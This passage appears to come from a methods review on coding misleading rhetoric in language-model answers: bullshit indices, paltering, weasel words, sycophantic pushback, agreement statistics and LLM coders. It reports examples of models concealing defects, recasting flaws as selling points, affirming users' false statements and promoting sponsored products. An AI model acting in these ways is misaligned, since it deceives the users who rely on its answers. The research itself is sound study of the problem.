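| GPT-4o, principal-agent | −0.43 | 0.957 | 0.57 |

All six pairs agree if each correlation is ten times too large, so that −0.48 should read −0.048. If the index values are right, disclosure was almost uncorrelated with p. If the correlations are right, GPT-4o-mini was moderately less likely to disclose a defect the higher the probability it gave that defect, which looks more like concealment than indifference. That reading would also mean that chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4o's index from 0.87 to 0.58, whereas the paper reports no significant change.

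A misplaced decimal point in the correlations is the more likely explanation. Liang and colleagues repeat the values 0.952 and 0.987 in the text and warn that scores so close to the maximum could hide further increases, which would make no sense if the score were 0.52. Only the underlying data could show which explanation is right. The preprint record listed a single version in July 2025, and in January 2026 the project page still cited the preprint and mentioned no correction.

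### What a first-token probability can establish

The index's validity also depends on whether p measures anything like belief. In the shopping scenarios, Liang and colleagues ask the model whether a product has a feature and tell it to reply with only "1" for yes or "2" for no. On BullshitEval, the permitted replies are "Yes" and "No". In both cases, they obtain p from the probability that the model assigns to the first token (a word or part of one) of the reply.

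This shows how the model responds to a direct question. Suppose a model, when asked directly, puts 95% of its probability on "no, this television lacks the feature" but then tells a customer that the television has it. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since the same model gives the right answer in another setting. A coder reading only the sales conversation could not have ruled ignorance out.

Treating p as a degree of belief is harder. The direct question has no option for "not specified", so a model without the information still has to divide its probability between yes and no, and a tendency to favour one reply would look like a belief. The paper acknowledges that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. Preference training also alters the network that answers the direct question, so a change in the index after training could come from the claims, the probabilities,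 or both.

The index compares two kinds of output, so a mismatch shows only that the model's answers depend on the setting. Calling this a disregard for its own beliefs requires a further argument that the model has beliefs.

### Can a model intend to mislead, or be indifferent?

Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu argued that language models have no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and defined the models' bullshit by what the designers intended. Liang and colleagues disagree. They attribute "effective intent" to a model based on the outcomes it prioritises and "effective belief" based on how it represents reality internally, and conclude that a model can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

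Wyatt's *Output first* summarises a much-discussed middle position from a 2024 article by Hicks, Humphries and Slater. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his or her aims, and soft bullshit if not. They hold that language models produce at least soft bullshit, and perhaps hard bullshit if a model can have intentions.

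Fisher doubts that the soft version avoids questions about minds. Indifference may itself be an attitude, which a mindless system could not have. Even if indifference is only the absence of an attitude, a bullshitter still has to *say* something, and on the usual view saying something requires intentions. Wind that makes a "shhh" in the trees, for example, has not told anyone to be quiet. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects more bluntly that a chatbot can simulate concern for truth without having any relationship to truth, much as it can simulate remorse.

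Fisher's own proposal defines bullshit by the model's process rather than its attitude. A model bullshits when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a statement that it has not first assessed for truth. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a cheerful account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. She took this as a sign that the system had begun to check its answers. That is plausible, but retraining could have produced the second answer without any separate check, and a coder who has only the text can't tell which happened.

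*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the indifference to the reward used in training. If training rewards answers for sounding convincing, whether or not they are accurate, the model produces bullshit even though no one is bullshitting. This account fits the evidence about raters and reward models, and it suggests comparing models trained with different rewards. It doesn't help with labelling individual answers, though, because the same training produced all of a model's answers. Soft bullshit is an extreme case of this problem, because if everything a model writes is soft bullshit, its prevalence is 100% by definition.

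That is one reason David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan argued in 2025 for judging the output instead, and Wyatt develops their suggestion. In his view, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He contrasts ChatGPT's list of five nonexistent philosophy articles with a critical report by Claude that found real flaws in a draft. By this test, the list is bullshit and the report is not, whatever went on inside either model. An assertion is more likely to fail the test if it is vague, trivial, irrelevant or fabricated.

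This test is a clear improvement for coders, who need to know the user's aims and the facts but don't have to infer what the model believes or intends. It may be too lenient on paltering. Telling an investor that a fund has had strong returns is true and relevant, so it furthers one aim of the inquiry, but it misleads the investor about whether to buy. The statement could still pass if an assertion only has to further *any* aim.

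Some parts of an answer, such as apologies and courtesies, are not assertions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that nobody expects an apology to track truth as an assertion does, so Frankfurt's charge of bullshit doesn't properly apply to one. The same is true of "I'd be happy to help you with that!", which opens many of the shopping answers. Without a rule for such courtesies, a coder might label them empty rhetoric, and the count would then mostly measure politeness.

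The dispute matters in practice mainly for paltering, the only one of the four categories whose short definition mentions intention. Researchers could replace that criterion with conditions they can check without knowing what the model intended: the model had access to a fact, its answer left the fact out, and a reasonable user would probably have chosen differently on learning it. The vacuum cleaner conversation meets all three. The customer required a HEPA filter, and the data listed one for Option C but did not specify Option B's filter. After training, the model recommended Option B as the cheapest that "may" meet the requirement. It mentioned Option C only as a good but more expensive choice, without saying that this option had the required filter.

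### Categories from theory and categories from transcripts

Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, asks for concepts aimed at specific types of faulty output in place of a blanket moral judgement. The four categories partly meet this request, but Liang and colleagues derived them by adapting types from a theory of human bullshit to machines. A researcher could instead start with transcripts by reading a sample of answers, noting recurring moves, grouping similar ones, writing definitions, and then testing the definitions on answers not used to write them.

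The two methods can produce different lists even from the same material. The paper prints seven BullshitEval conversations, and in at least four of them the model admits a defect and recasts it as an attraction:

- The fund's opaque strategies allow it "to operate with flexibility".
- An apartment with little natural light and no amenities is "a blank canvas".
- Repairing the used car's misfiring engine "could enhance its value".
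- Dating advice based on unverified data draws on "rebellious intuition".

None of the four categories describes this move well. Paltering fits poorly because the model has disclosed the defect, and the reply is neither vague nor quite empty. A coder could call the supposed advantage an unverified claim, but that label would not capture how the answer presents an objection as a selling point. Someone building categories from these transcripts would probably give the move its own name. Liang and colleagues chose the conversations as illustrations, so the conversations show that the move occurs but not how often.

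Researchers who start from theory fix their categories before seeing the results. This makes it harder to define a tactic around one model's behavior, and other researchers can apply the same list to new models. Categories drawn from transcripts risk describing only the prompts and models they came from. For example, a list built from BullshitEval would be full of sales talk, because most of its assistants are recommending something.

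Many schemes fall between the two. Jones and colleagues, for example, started with a list of candidate strategies and shortened it after their raters had tried it out. This removes categories that models rarely use, but a tactic missing from the original list can be added only if someone reading the transcripts notices it.

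## Should coders label phrases, answers or whole conversations?

After defining the categories, a researcher has to decide how much text each label should cover. No single unit suits every category, because coders can recognise some tactics from two words, but others only by comparing a whole answer with facts it leaves out.

| Unit | What its labels capture | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Span (a marked phrase or passage) | Where a tactic occurs, how often, and in what words | Anything the answer omits |
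| Sentence | Rates that are easy to compare, because the boundaries are fixed | Moves that run across sentences, and repeated tactics within one |
| Answer, or one turn | The overall impression, including important omissions | The number of occurrences and their prominence |
| Conversation | Pressure that builds up, and changes of position | The order of events |

A coder can label weasel words such as "many doctors" from the phrase alone. Paltering can't be labeled this way because each phrase may be fine on its own. An assistant that praises a fund's strong past returns is paltering only if the fund is risky and the assistant never mentions the risk. A clear warning three paragraphs later would change the label, so the coder has to read the whole answer and know whether the fund is risky.

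Sentences are convenient units to label, but few tactics fit them exactly. In the news articles that Da San Martino and colleagues studied, the average sentence was 112.5 characters long and the average marked passage was 47. A sentence labelled as loaded language therefore consists mostly of ordinary wording. Passages casting doubt on someone averaged 123 characters and often spanned more than one sentence.

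Span coding gives the most detail but takes the most work. Annotating 451 articles and settling disagreements between annotators took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes per article. Researchers can later turn span labels into labels for answers or conversations, but they can't recover the spans from a yes-or-no label on a whole answer or conversation.

Labels for whole conversations don't record the order of events. Jones and colleagues gave each conversation 14 yes-or-no tags, so flattery received the same tag whether the model complimented someone before they changed their mind or congratulated them afterwards. With these tags, the odds of persuasion were 1.55 times as high when the model flattered the person. When the researchers tagged only the model's opening message and adjusted for how the person had begun the conversation, the odds ratio was 2.49. This makes it less likely that the flattery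 was just a response to agreement. To show that flattery caused the agreement, an experiment would have to assign it at random.

### Why longer answers seem to contain more tactics

Suppose each sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a tactic, independently of the others. The probability that an answer with *n* sentences contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, the tactic appears in 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, of four-sentence answers and in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of 20-sentence answers. The difference comes entirely from length, because the rate per sentence is the same.

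Differences in length could distort several of the most interesting comparisons. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, so preference training may lengthen them. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote messages about four times as long as those of human advisers. In both cases, counting how many answers contain a tactic would partly measure length.

The formula probably overstates the effect of length, because tactics cluster within answers. At the other extreme, if one answer in 20 used weasel words in every sentence and the rest never did, the rate per sentence would still be 5%, but the share of answers containing the tactic would also be 5%, however long they were. Real answers lie between these extremes, so researchers should measure the effect of length in their own data before correcting for it.

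A common remedy is to report occurrences per sentence or per 1,000 words. This works reasonably well for tactics that can recur throughout an answer, such as weasel words, but less well for an opening compliment, which usually occurs once. A single compliment gives a rate of 25 per 100 sentences in a four-sentence answer but only five per 100 in a 20-sentence answer. Padding an answer with neutral sentences would also lower its rate without removing anything misleading.

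Dividing by length works worst for omissions. An answer that conceals a fund's risk contains one omission whether it has four sentences or 20, so a rate per sentence makes the longer answer look less misleading, even though it had more room for a warning. A better denominator is the number of answers in which the model had an important fact to disclose.

### Three ways to say how common a tactic is

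A study can report the share of answers that contain a tactic, the tactic's share of all the tactics found, or how often it occurs per length of text. The same two tactics can rank differently depending on the measure.

An invented sample contains 80 short answers of 100 words each and 20 long answers of 1,000 words each. Sixty of the short answers contain one courteous concession each. Each long answer contains five vague attributions, and the sample contains no other tactics.

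| Measure | Courteous concession | Vague attribution | More common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers containing it | 60% | 20% | Concession |
| Share of all tactics found | 37.5% | 62.5% | Attribution |
| Occurrences per 1,000 words, whole sample | 2.1 | 3.6 | Attribution |
| Occurrences per 1,000 words, averaged over answers | 6.0 | 1.0 | Concession |

Within one sample, tactics rank in the same order by share of all tactics as by rate over the whole text, because both measures divide the same counts by a constant. The two measures can diverge between samples. If a new version of the model made half as many concessions but was otherwise unchanged, vague attribution would rise from 62.5% to 77% of all tactics, even though the model used it as often as before. Short answers dominate the table's last row because that row gives every answer equal weight.

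Published work mixes these measures. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro argue for or against public policies and used an LLM coder to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The chart of individual cues divides each by the total number of cues, so a cue that made up a third of the total under both sets of instructions would look equally common in both, even though responses with cues were more than three times as frequent when the model was told to manipulate. To test whether cues went with changes of mind, the researchers coded whole dialogues, recording whether each cue occurred anywhere in them.

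Even "per article" can be ambiguous. Da San Martino and colleagues report that loaded language appears 6.7 times per article and name calling 4.7 times. Dividing their totals by all 451 articles gives 5.6 and 2.9, so the published averages probably leave out articles that never use the technique. The ranking of techniques also depends on whether one counts passages or measures the amount of marked text. Loaded language has more than four times as many passages as doubt, but doubt covers more text, at about 69,000 characters compared with 60,000 (the number of passages multiplied by their average length).

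### What one label per answer hides

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labelled individual phrases to study how models respond when a user states something false. Earlier studies of sycophancy usually gave each answer one label, recording whether the model challenged the error or went along with it.

The researchers took exam questions from MMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test, and completed them with wrong options to make false statements, such as the claim that sunspots increase every hundred years. The full set had 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and 895 true ones. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the statements in three kinds of request: a direct question about whether the statement was true, a student asking for search terms to study the topic, and a professor asking for academic papers on it. The student and professor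 requests are closer to everyday use because the error is in the background to a different question.

The scheme has two categories for challenging the statement and two for affirming it.

| Category | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | Directly calls the statement wrong | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | Hedges, qualifies or contrasts | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
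| Praise | Compliments the statement | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | Treats the statement as at least partly right | "validates your finding" |

The researchers began with seven categories and merged those whose boundaries coders kept disputing. They also dropped restatements of the false claim, which can sometimes reinforce a misconception, because coders struggled to recognise paraphrases of technical material. For a similar reason, they told coders to ignore facts that contradicted the statement unless a phrase such as "in actuality" signalled the contradiction. The scheme therefore measures how clearly a model signals disagreement, and an answer that gives the correct figure without such a signal counts as no pushback.

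Two native speakers per language checked 200 lines of model answers. Their agreement was high on kappa (0.80 to 0.89) and fairly high on gamma, which accounts for both a span's position and its label. But the coders working in German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba first saw the lead coder's labels on an English translation, which probably raised their agreement. The English pair, who did not have this help, reached a kappa of 0.82. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which labelled the full set of answers, agreed somewhat less well with the human coders (0.67 to 0.78) and did worst on indirect pushback. The researchers had also used Gemini to find candidate lines for the check, so phrases it tends to miss may be underrepresented there.

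Across the student and professor requests, 65.3% of answers contained some pushback. A study with one label per answer might report that figure and conclude that models usually correct their users. The phrase labels give a less reassuring picture:

- **Mixed signals:** 29.4% of all answers combined pushback with affirmation, or about 45% of those that pushed back. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of all answers was 60.1%. Most models usually put the affirmation first.
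- **Indirectness:** Typically, fewer than half of the answers that pushed back contained an explicit refutation. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most contained only indirect pushback.
- **Deference:** Models challenged a statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend.
- **Dilution:** The average answer ran to 46.7 lines, with pushback in only two or three of them.

The same behaviour thus appears in about two-thirds of answers but only about one line in 20, and the share of lines better indicates how easily a hurried student could miss the correction.

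To test whether readers missed it, the researchers recruited 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each person read five answers of one type: explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Participants rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading. They also picked out useful search terms, a task that disguised the study's purpose.

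Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. After explicit refutation, English speakers judged the false statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of their final ratings and German speakers in 43.8%, compared with 28.7% and 28.6% after indirect pushback alone. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect on ratings.

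These results support keeping explicit and indirect pushback separate, but they don't isolate the effect of wording, because the groups read different answers whose explanations could also differ. There were only about 25 people per type of answer in each language. The researchers also chose answers with the relevant phrases in the first fifth of the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about later corrections, which readers might miss even more often.

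Phrase labels also help in judging a remedy. The researchers made models begin their answers with "Wait a minute", which increased pushback, although some models also challenged true statements more often. With the four categories, the researchers could check whether the extra pushback was clear or came with more praise, whereas with a single label, both would have counted as improvements.

### One label or several, and how much context?

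Under single-label coding, a coder picks the main category for each unit. The shares add up to 100%, which makes them easy to chart, but secondary tactics go uncounted. Da San Martino and colleagues let marked passages overlap because writers often use name calling or loaded language to cast doubt on someone. If coders had to choose one label, a rule that favoured doubt would make loaded language look rarer.

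Multi-label coding avoids this by asking about every category separately, as Liang and colleagues did with their four yes-or-no flags per answer. Because one answer can have several flags, readers can't add up the percentages to find how many answers contain any tactic. If 40% of answers contain empty rhetoric and 30% contain paltering, anywhere from 40% to 70% contain at least one of them. A flag also doesn't show whether an answer contains one weasel phrase or ten. A combined flag for "any tactic" becomes less useful as the list of categories grows, because more answers will contain something on it.

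Coders also need the right amount of context for each category. The 1,200 people who checked Liang and colleagues' scheme saw only the user's question and the model's answer, without the assistant's background information. Someone judging the pitch for the fund might have had no way to know that the fund was risky and that the pitch left this out. But missing context can't explain all of their disagreement, because they agreed even less about weasel words than about paltering.

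*Pushback in a Haystack* showed coders the line to be labelled with the rest of the answer greyed out. This is sensible for labelling phrases, because "however" counts as pushback only if it is directed at the user's statement. To label paltering, coders also need the background facts. Those facts could influence how they read the wording, so researchers could have them label the wording first and show them the background only when they look for omissions.

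## How well do human coders agree?

Two coders using the same definitions often label the same answer differently. Published agreement figures for rhetorical tactics range from barely better than chance to nearly perfect, but they are hard to compare because they depend on the statistic used, how common the tactic is, and whether the coders had already discussed the texts.

### Percentage agreement, kappa, alpha and gamma

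Percentage agreement is the share of units to which two coders give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement the coders would reach if each kept their own labelling rate but applied the labels at random. If one coder flags a share *a* of the answers and the other flags a share *b*, then Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

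Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the labels and paired them at random. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels, so it suits studies in which different people rate different answers.

Neither statistic is ideal for spans, because coders also have to decide where a tactic begins and ends, and the passages they mark can overlap. Gamma handles this by matching up different coders' passages to minimize the total mismatch in position and label. It then compares that mismatch with the mismatch between randomly placed passages. Like kappa, alpha and gamma are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but a gamma of 0.5 doesn't represent the same amount of agreement as a kappa of 0.5.

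### Why rare tactics lower kappa

Suppose two coders label 1,000 answers and agree on 96% of them. Kappa then depends heavily on how often they flag the tactic.

| | Each coder flags 4% | Each coder flags 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the answer | 20 | 480 |
| Only one flags it | 40 | 40 |
| Neither flags it | 940 | 480 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 50% |
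| **Kappa** | **0.48** | **0.92** |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in agreement, though it can look like a statistical quirk. When the tactic is rare, the coders agree on only 20 of the 60 answers that either of them flagged, compared with 480 of 520 when it is common.

Kappa is undefined when both coders find no cases of a tactic, or when both find it in every case, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula becomes 0/0. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) analysed spoken conversations with GPT-4o about feminism and found reframing in 98% of them. Kappa for reframing was undefined because both coders had given every case in the agreement check the same value. Such perfect agreement is no evidence that the coders could tell a case from a non-case.

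Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when a label is very rare or very common. In the example above, AC1 is higher for the rare tactic (0.96) than for the common one (0.92), while kappa is higher for the common one. The four counts in the table are more informative than either statistic.

Researchers can also raise kappa by choosing a sample in which the tactic is more common. For example, two coders might each catch 80% of the real cases and wrongly flag 5% of the other answers, independently of each other. If half the answers contain the tactic, their kappa is 0.58. If one in 20 does, their kappa falls to 0.33, although their raw agreement rises from 79% to 89%. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) checked its coding on a deliberately balanced sample, and warns for this reason that its kappas aren't comparable with kappas measured at natural rates.

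Rare categories also explain the gap between two agreement figures from Poungpeth and colleagues, who had two experts label 53 model answers using the list of 40 persuasion techniques. The macro-averaged kappa, which gives every technique's kappa equal weight, was 0.597, and the micro-averaged kappa was 0.847. A micro average usually pools all the yes-or-no decisions, here 53 × 40 = 2,120, and calculates one kappa from them.

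In a sample of 53 answers, a single disagreement can reduce a rare technique's kappa to zero. This happens when one expert flags the technique once and the other never does, even though they agree on the other 52 answers. If one expert flags a common technique in 35 answers and the other flags the same 35 plus one more, kappa is 0.96. The macro average counts both techniques equally, while the common one has more influence on the micro average.

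Pooling decisions across techniques also raises kappa when coders merely know which techniques are common. Suppose two coders ignore the text and independently flag logical appeal in a random 90% of answers and threats in a random 10%. Kappa is zero for each technique, but across the pooled decisions the coders flag 50% and agree on 82%, for a kappa of 0.64. The higher figure from Poungpeth and colleagues is therefore weak support for their counts of rarer techniques.

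### Agreement on misleading tactics in model answers

Liang and colleagues tested whether people could apply their four categories to 30 answers from BullshitEval. A different group of ten people judged each combination of answer and category, for a total of 1,200 participants. Each participant read the definitions, judged whether one tactic was present in one conversation, and explained the decision in a sentence or two. Alpha was 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

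These figures are very low, though the one for weasel words may overstate how much the raters disagreed. Liang and colleagues attribute a low kappa between their LLM coder and the human majority on this category to lopsided labels, which would lower the raters' alpha too. If most raters saw weasel words in nearly every answer, alpha could be near zero even though they usually agreed. The paper reports only alpha for agreement among the raters, so readers can't tell how much of the low figure is due to lopsided labels.

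A second study, with 300 participants, produced much higher percentages. Ten people per scenario saw the LLM coder's labels and reasons, then said whether they agreed. On average, 96% agreed with its judgment on empty rhetoric, 92% on paltering, 90% on weasel words and 89% on unverified claims.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the labels first probably anchored people's answers. The explanations may have helped some participants notice things they would have missed, but others may have just deferred to a plausible argument. Showing another group equally fluent reasons for the opposite labels would help separate these possibilities. The study measures how acceptable people found the labels, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen the same ones independently.

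### Which categories are hardest?

Similar categories were difficult to code in a very different study, *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025). Two experts marked 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health. Several of these types closely resemble tactics in the scheme for model answers.

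| What the coder has to judge | Crowd, model answers (alpha) | Experts, Italian posts (gamma) |
|---|---|---|
| Are true facts selected misleadingly? | Paltering, 0.11 | Cherry picking, 0.34 |
| Is the wording too vague? | Weasel words, 0.03 | Vagueness, 0.37 |
| Does the claim lack support? | Unverified claim, 0.18 | Evading the burden of proof, 0.43 |
| Is this a slogan? | Not in the scheme | Slogan, 0.71 |

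The two columns use different statistics, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Coders agreed least on cherry picking and vagueness among the 20 fallacies, and least on their counterparts among the four tactics in model answers.

Misleading but true statements are hard to code because some of the evidence is outside the text. A coder has to decide whether the statement is true, whether the writer left something out, whether the omission matters, and whether a reasonable reader would draw the wrong conclusion. If two coders agreed on each question 90% of the time, and agreement on one question was independent of agreement on the others, they would agree on all four for only about 66% of answers. Slogans are easier to code because coders can recognize them by their form alone.

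Vague wording is also difficult because coders, who can usually see the word "might", have to decide how much hedging is too much. Loaded language requires a similar judgment of degree, and the experts' agreement on it was low (gamma = 0.44), even though the marked passages averaged only 2.5 words or punctuation marks. The experts agreed far better (0.71) on passages that cast doubt on someone, which were over six times as long.

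Agreement also falls when coders have more labels to choose from. In the earlier fallacy studies that Helwe and colleagues compiled, the highest kappa was 0.79, from Habernal and colleagues (2018), whose coders looked only for personal attacks. Sahai and colleagues (2021) had coders check for one given fallacy at a time and reported 0.515 overall, and 0.38 to 0.64 for individual fallacies. Goffredo and colleagues (2022) reported alphas of 0.46 to 0.60 for fallacies in American political debates.

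Helwe and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked four outside annotators to code 20 texts from *MAFALDA*. They scored these codings against their own using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of an annotator's marks that were correct with the share of the reference marks that the annotator found. The average was 0.75 for detecting any fallacy, 0.35 for choosing among three broad groups, and 0.19 for choosing among the 23 specific types. It is therefore much safer to report that a text contains a fallacy than to report a specific type, such as false causality.

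Researchers can improve their agreement figures by dropping categories that coders find difficult, as Jones and colleagues did with strategies their raters couldn't apply reliably. This makes the remaining counts more trustworthy, but the scheme may then cover misleading omissions badly, even if it covers conspicuous tactics well.

### Training, discussion and adjudication

Researchers commonly reduce disagreement in three ways. In training, coders practise on examples before coding begins. In discussion, they compare their labels and may change them. In adjudication, someone else settles any remaining disagreements. All three can improve the final labels, and training and discussion can also help coders agree when they later label new texts independently. But agreement on texts they have already discussed doesn't measure how well they agree on their own.

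For the 2019 propaganda corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues split the articles between two pairs of professional annotators. The two annotators in each pair marked the same articles independently, then met with a third person, the consolidator, to agree on a final version.

| Comparison | Gamma, location only | Gamma, location and technique |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, working independently | 0.30 | 0.24 |
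| Second pair, working independently | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Each annotator against the final version | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.74 |

Helwe and colleagues describe this as a rise in agreement from 0.26 to 0.60, the averages of the right-hand column before and after consolidation. But the later figures compare each annotator with a version they helped to write, so a new pair of coders might still start near 0.26.

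Most of the disagreement came from passages that only one annotator had marked, and relatively little from different labels on the same passage. Annotators marked 11,122 passages that their partner had not, and 5,921 of these (53%) were kept in the final corpus of 7,485 passages. If both totals count passages in the same way, nearly four in five of the final passages were first marked by only one annotator. A count based on one person's reading would have missed many of them.

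Later studies are easy to misread for the same reason. Kmainasi and colleagues report gammas of 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English. These should be compared with the 0.60 figure, which also measures individual annotators against consolidated labels, so they don't show that agreement has doubled since 2019. Poungpeth and colleagues write that their experts coded independently, then resolved disagreements through discussion, "which resulted in" the published kappas. This leaves unclear whether they calculated kappa before or after the discussion. If they calculated it after, it overstates how well the experts agreed on their own.

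Ramponi and colleagues measured agreement before and after discussion in five rounds of 60, 120, 180, 360 and 720 posts. The gap shrank over the rounds, which suggests that earlier discussions had taught the experts to code new posts more alike. Agreement after discussion stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 for locating fallacies and between 0.5 and 0.6 for naming them. The experts still did not fully agree after about 380 hours of work, including discussions.

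The best evidence of reliability comes from texts that the coders have not discussed. After training, researchers can give coders a new sample, calculate agreement before any discussion, and then resolve disagreements.

Researchers should also state how they settled disagreements between coders, because the rule affects prevalence. Poungpeth and colleagues counted a technique as present if either expert had marked it, and Liang and colleagues counted a tactic as present when coders split 5–5. Both rules give higher counts than requiring a clear majority would.

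### Crowds and experts

Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but they usually have little time to learn a long list of definitions. Liang and colleagues' participants each made one judgment in a session that typically lasted five minutes, so none could learn from earlier cases. This lack of practice, rather than the categories themselves, may explain some of the low agreement.

Da San Martino and colleagues decided against using crowd workers, partly because they would have had to memorise 18 techniques and partly because workers in a trial tended not to recognise propaganda when they shared its views. Helwe and colleagues coded the texts themselves, citing an estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on one crowdsourcing site use ChatGPT for their tasks.

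Experts are not a complete solution, as the low initial agreement in the propaganda corpus shows. Crowds also have an advantage in numbers, because random errors partly cancel out when researchers average many ratings. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of the average of *k* ratings from the reliability *r* of one:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging the ratings of ten people raises an individual reliability of 0.18 to about 0.69, and 0.11 to 0.55. For weasel words, it raises reliability from 0.03 to only 0.24. Averaging does not correct errors that most raters share, such as overlooking an omission because no rater knows the background facts.

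No study described here had both crowds and trained experts code the same answers with the same categories, so the published figures can't show how much expertise helps. A sensible compromise would be to use trained coders where recognizing a tactic requires background facts, and larger groups of ordinary readers for impressions such as whether a hedge sounds evasive.

### What coders know about the source

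Coders' expectations about who wrote a text may influence their judgments, even when the definitions are careful. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions, which differed only in what participants were told about the author.

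| Stated author | Average logic rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None given | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

People gave sound comments similar ratings in every condition, averaging 3.84. Those who saw no author rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, but the gap was only about 0.5 for those who believed a human had written them. People who saw either of the two more trusted labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the idea that they checked the reasoning less carefully.

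Knowing the source of a text is most likely to bias studies that compare model answers with human writing. Coders may excuse faults in the human texts and then report that models use more fallacies. The risk is lower in studies of model answers alone, since texts labeled as AI-written received ratings close to those of unlabeled texts. Nahar and colleagues' participants were not trained coders and rated texts instead of naming fallacies, so the effect on professional coding could be smaller.

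Researchers can still take the easy precaution of hiding the source by mixing human and model texts in random order and removing names, greetings and distinctive formatting. Some coders will recognise a chatbot's style anyway, so it would help to ask coders afterwards to guess each text's source and check whether their guesses predict their labels.

### Is disagreement noise or interpretation?

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that a text has one right label and that coders sometimes miss it. There is good evidence that coders make such errors. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a coder's threshold for one category, thinking aloud, shifted after a pause. The coder then relabelled the first 65 items without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa between the two attempts was 0.40 for thinking aloud and 0.84 to 0.96 for the other categories,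 so the coder's thinking-aloud labels probably didn't reflect a settled interpretation.

Other disagreements are stable. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, had seven students decide whether each of 620 online posts and comments contained a story. Overall agreement was 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two coders. When the researchers split the students into two groups by how well they agreed with each other, agreement rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other.

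Grouping people by agreement would raise these figures even if the differences were partly random. Stronger evidence is that the students kept exactly the same order, from strictest to most generous, in two random halves of the data. The study was about stories, but "weasel words" and "empty rhetoric" also leave room for strict and generous readings. A coder can consistently misunderstand a definition, so consistent readings aren't all equally good.

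Ramponi and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement by having the experts discuss their labels. The experts corrected slips of attention but kept both labels when each could defend their own. After these discussions, one expert still had 147 false analogies and the other 92, in the same posts and after the same training. An average of about 120 would look precise but hide this 60% difference.

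Using only the cases coders agree on can be misleading too. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), two coders judged whether an AI companion's new descriptions of itself added anything to its earlier ones, and agreed on 58 of 100 pairs. An estimate based on these labels was roughly a third when the researchers used only the agreed pairs, but 63% with one coder's labels and 52% with the other's.

When a tactic depends on a reader's impression, the share of coders who see it is useful information. If six out of ten readers find a sentence evasive, "60% of readers find this evasive" describes it better than a majority label of "evasive". But when coders disagree because some don't know a relevant fact, researchers should supply the fact and have those coders label the sentence again. For example, a coder without medical knowledge might accept the ten-day statistic in the antibiotic answer.

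## Can language models do the coding?

Many of the largest counts of rhetorical tactics come from LLM coders, because people can't label thousands of long answers quickly or cheaply. The best-tested coders now match trained people on conspicuous tactics. But validation samples are often too small to show how well the coders detect rare tactics. Even fairly accurate labels can give the wrong result when researchers compare two groups.

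### From codebook to full run

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book, most of them with a chatbot's help. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, and in three of the five versions of the experiment the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote them. They then used language models to code how it had described each book:

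1. Two researchers wrote the codebook. They annotated small samples of conversations in their own words, grouped the notes and drafted definitions, then repeated this on fresh samples until the categories were stable. They ended up with six strategies that promote a book and five that disparage it.
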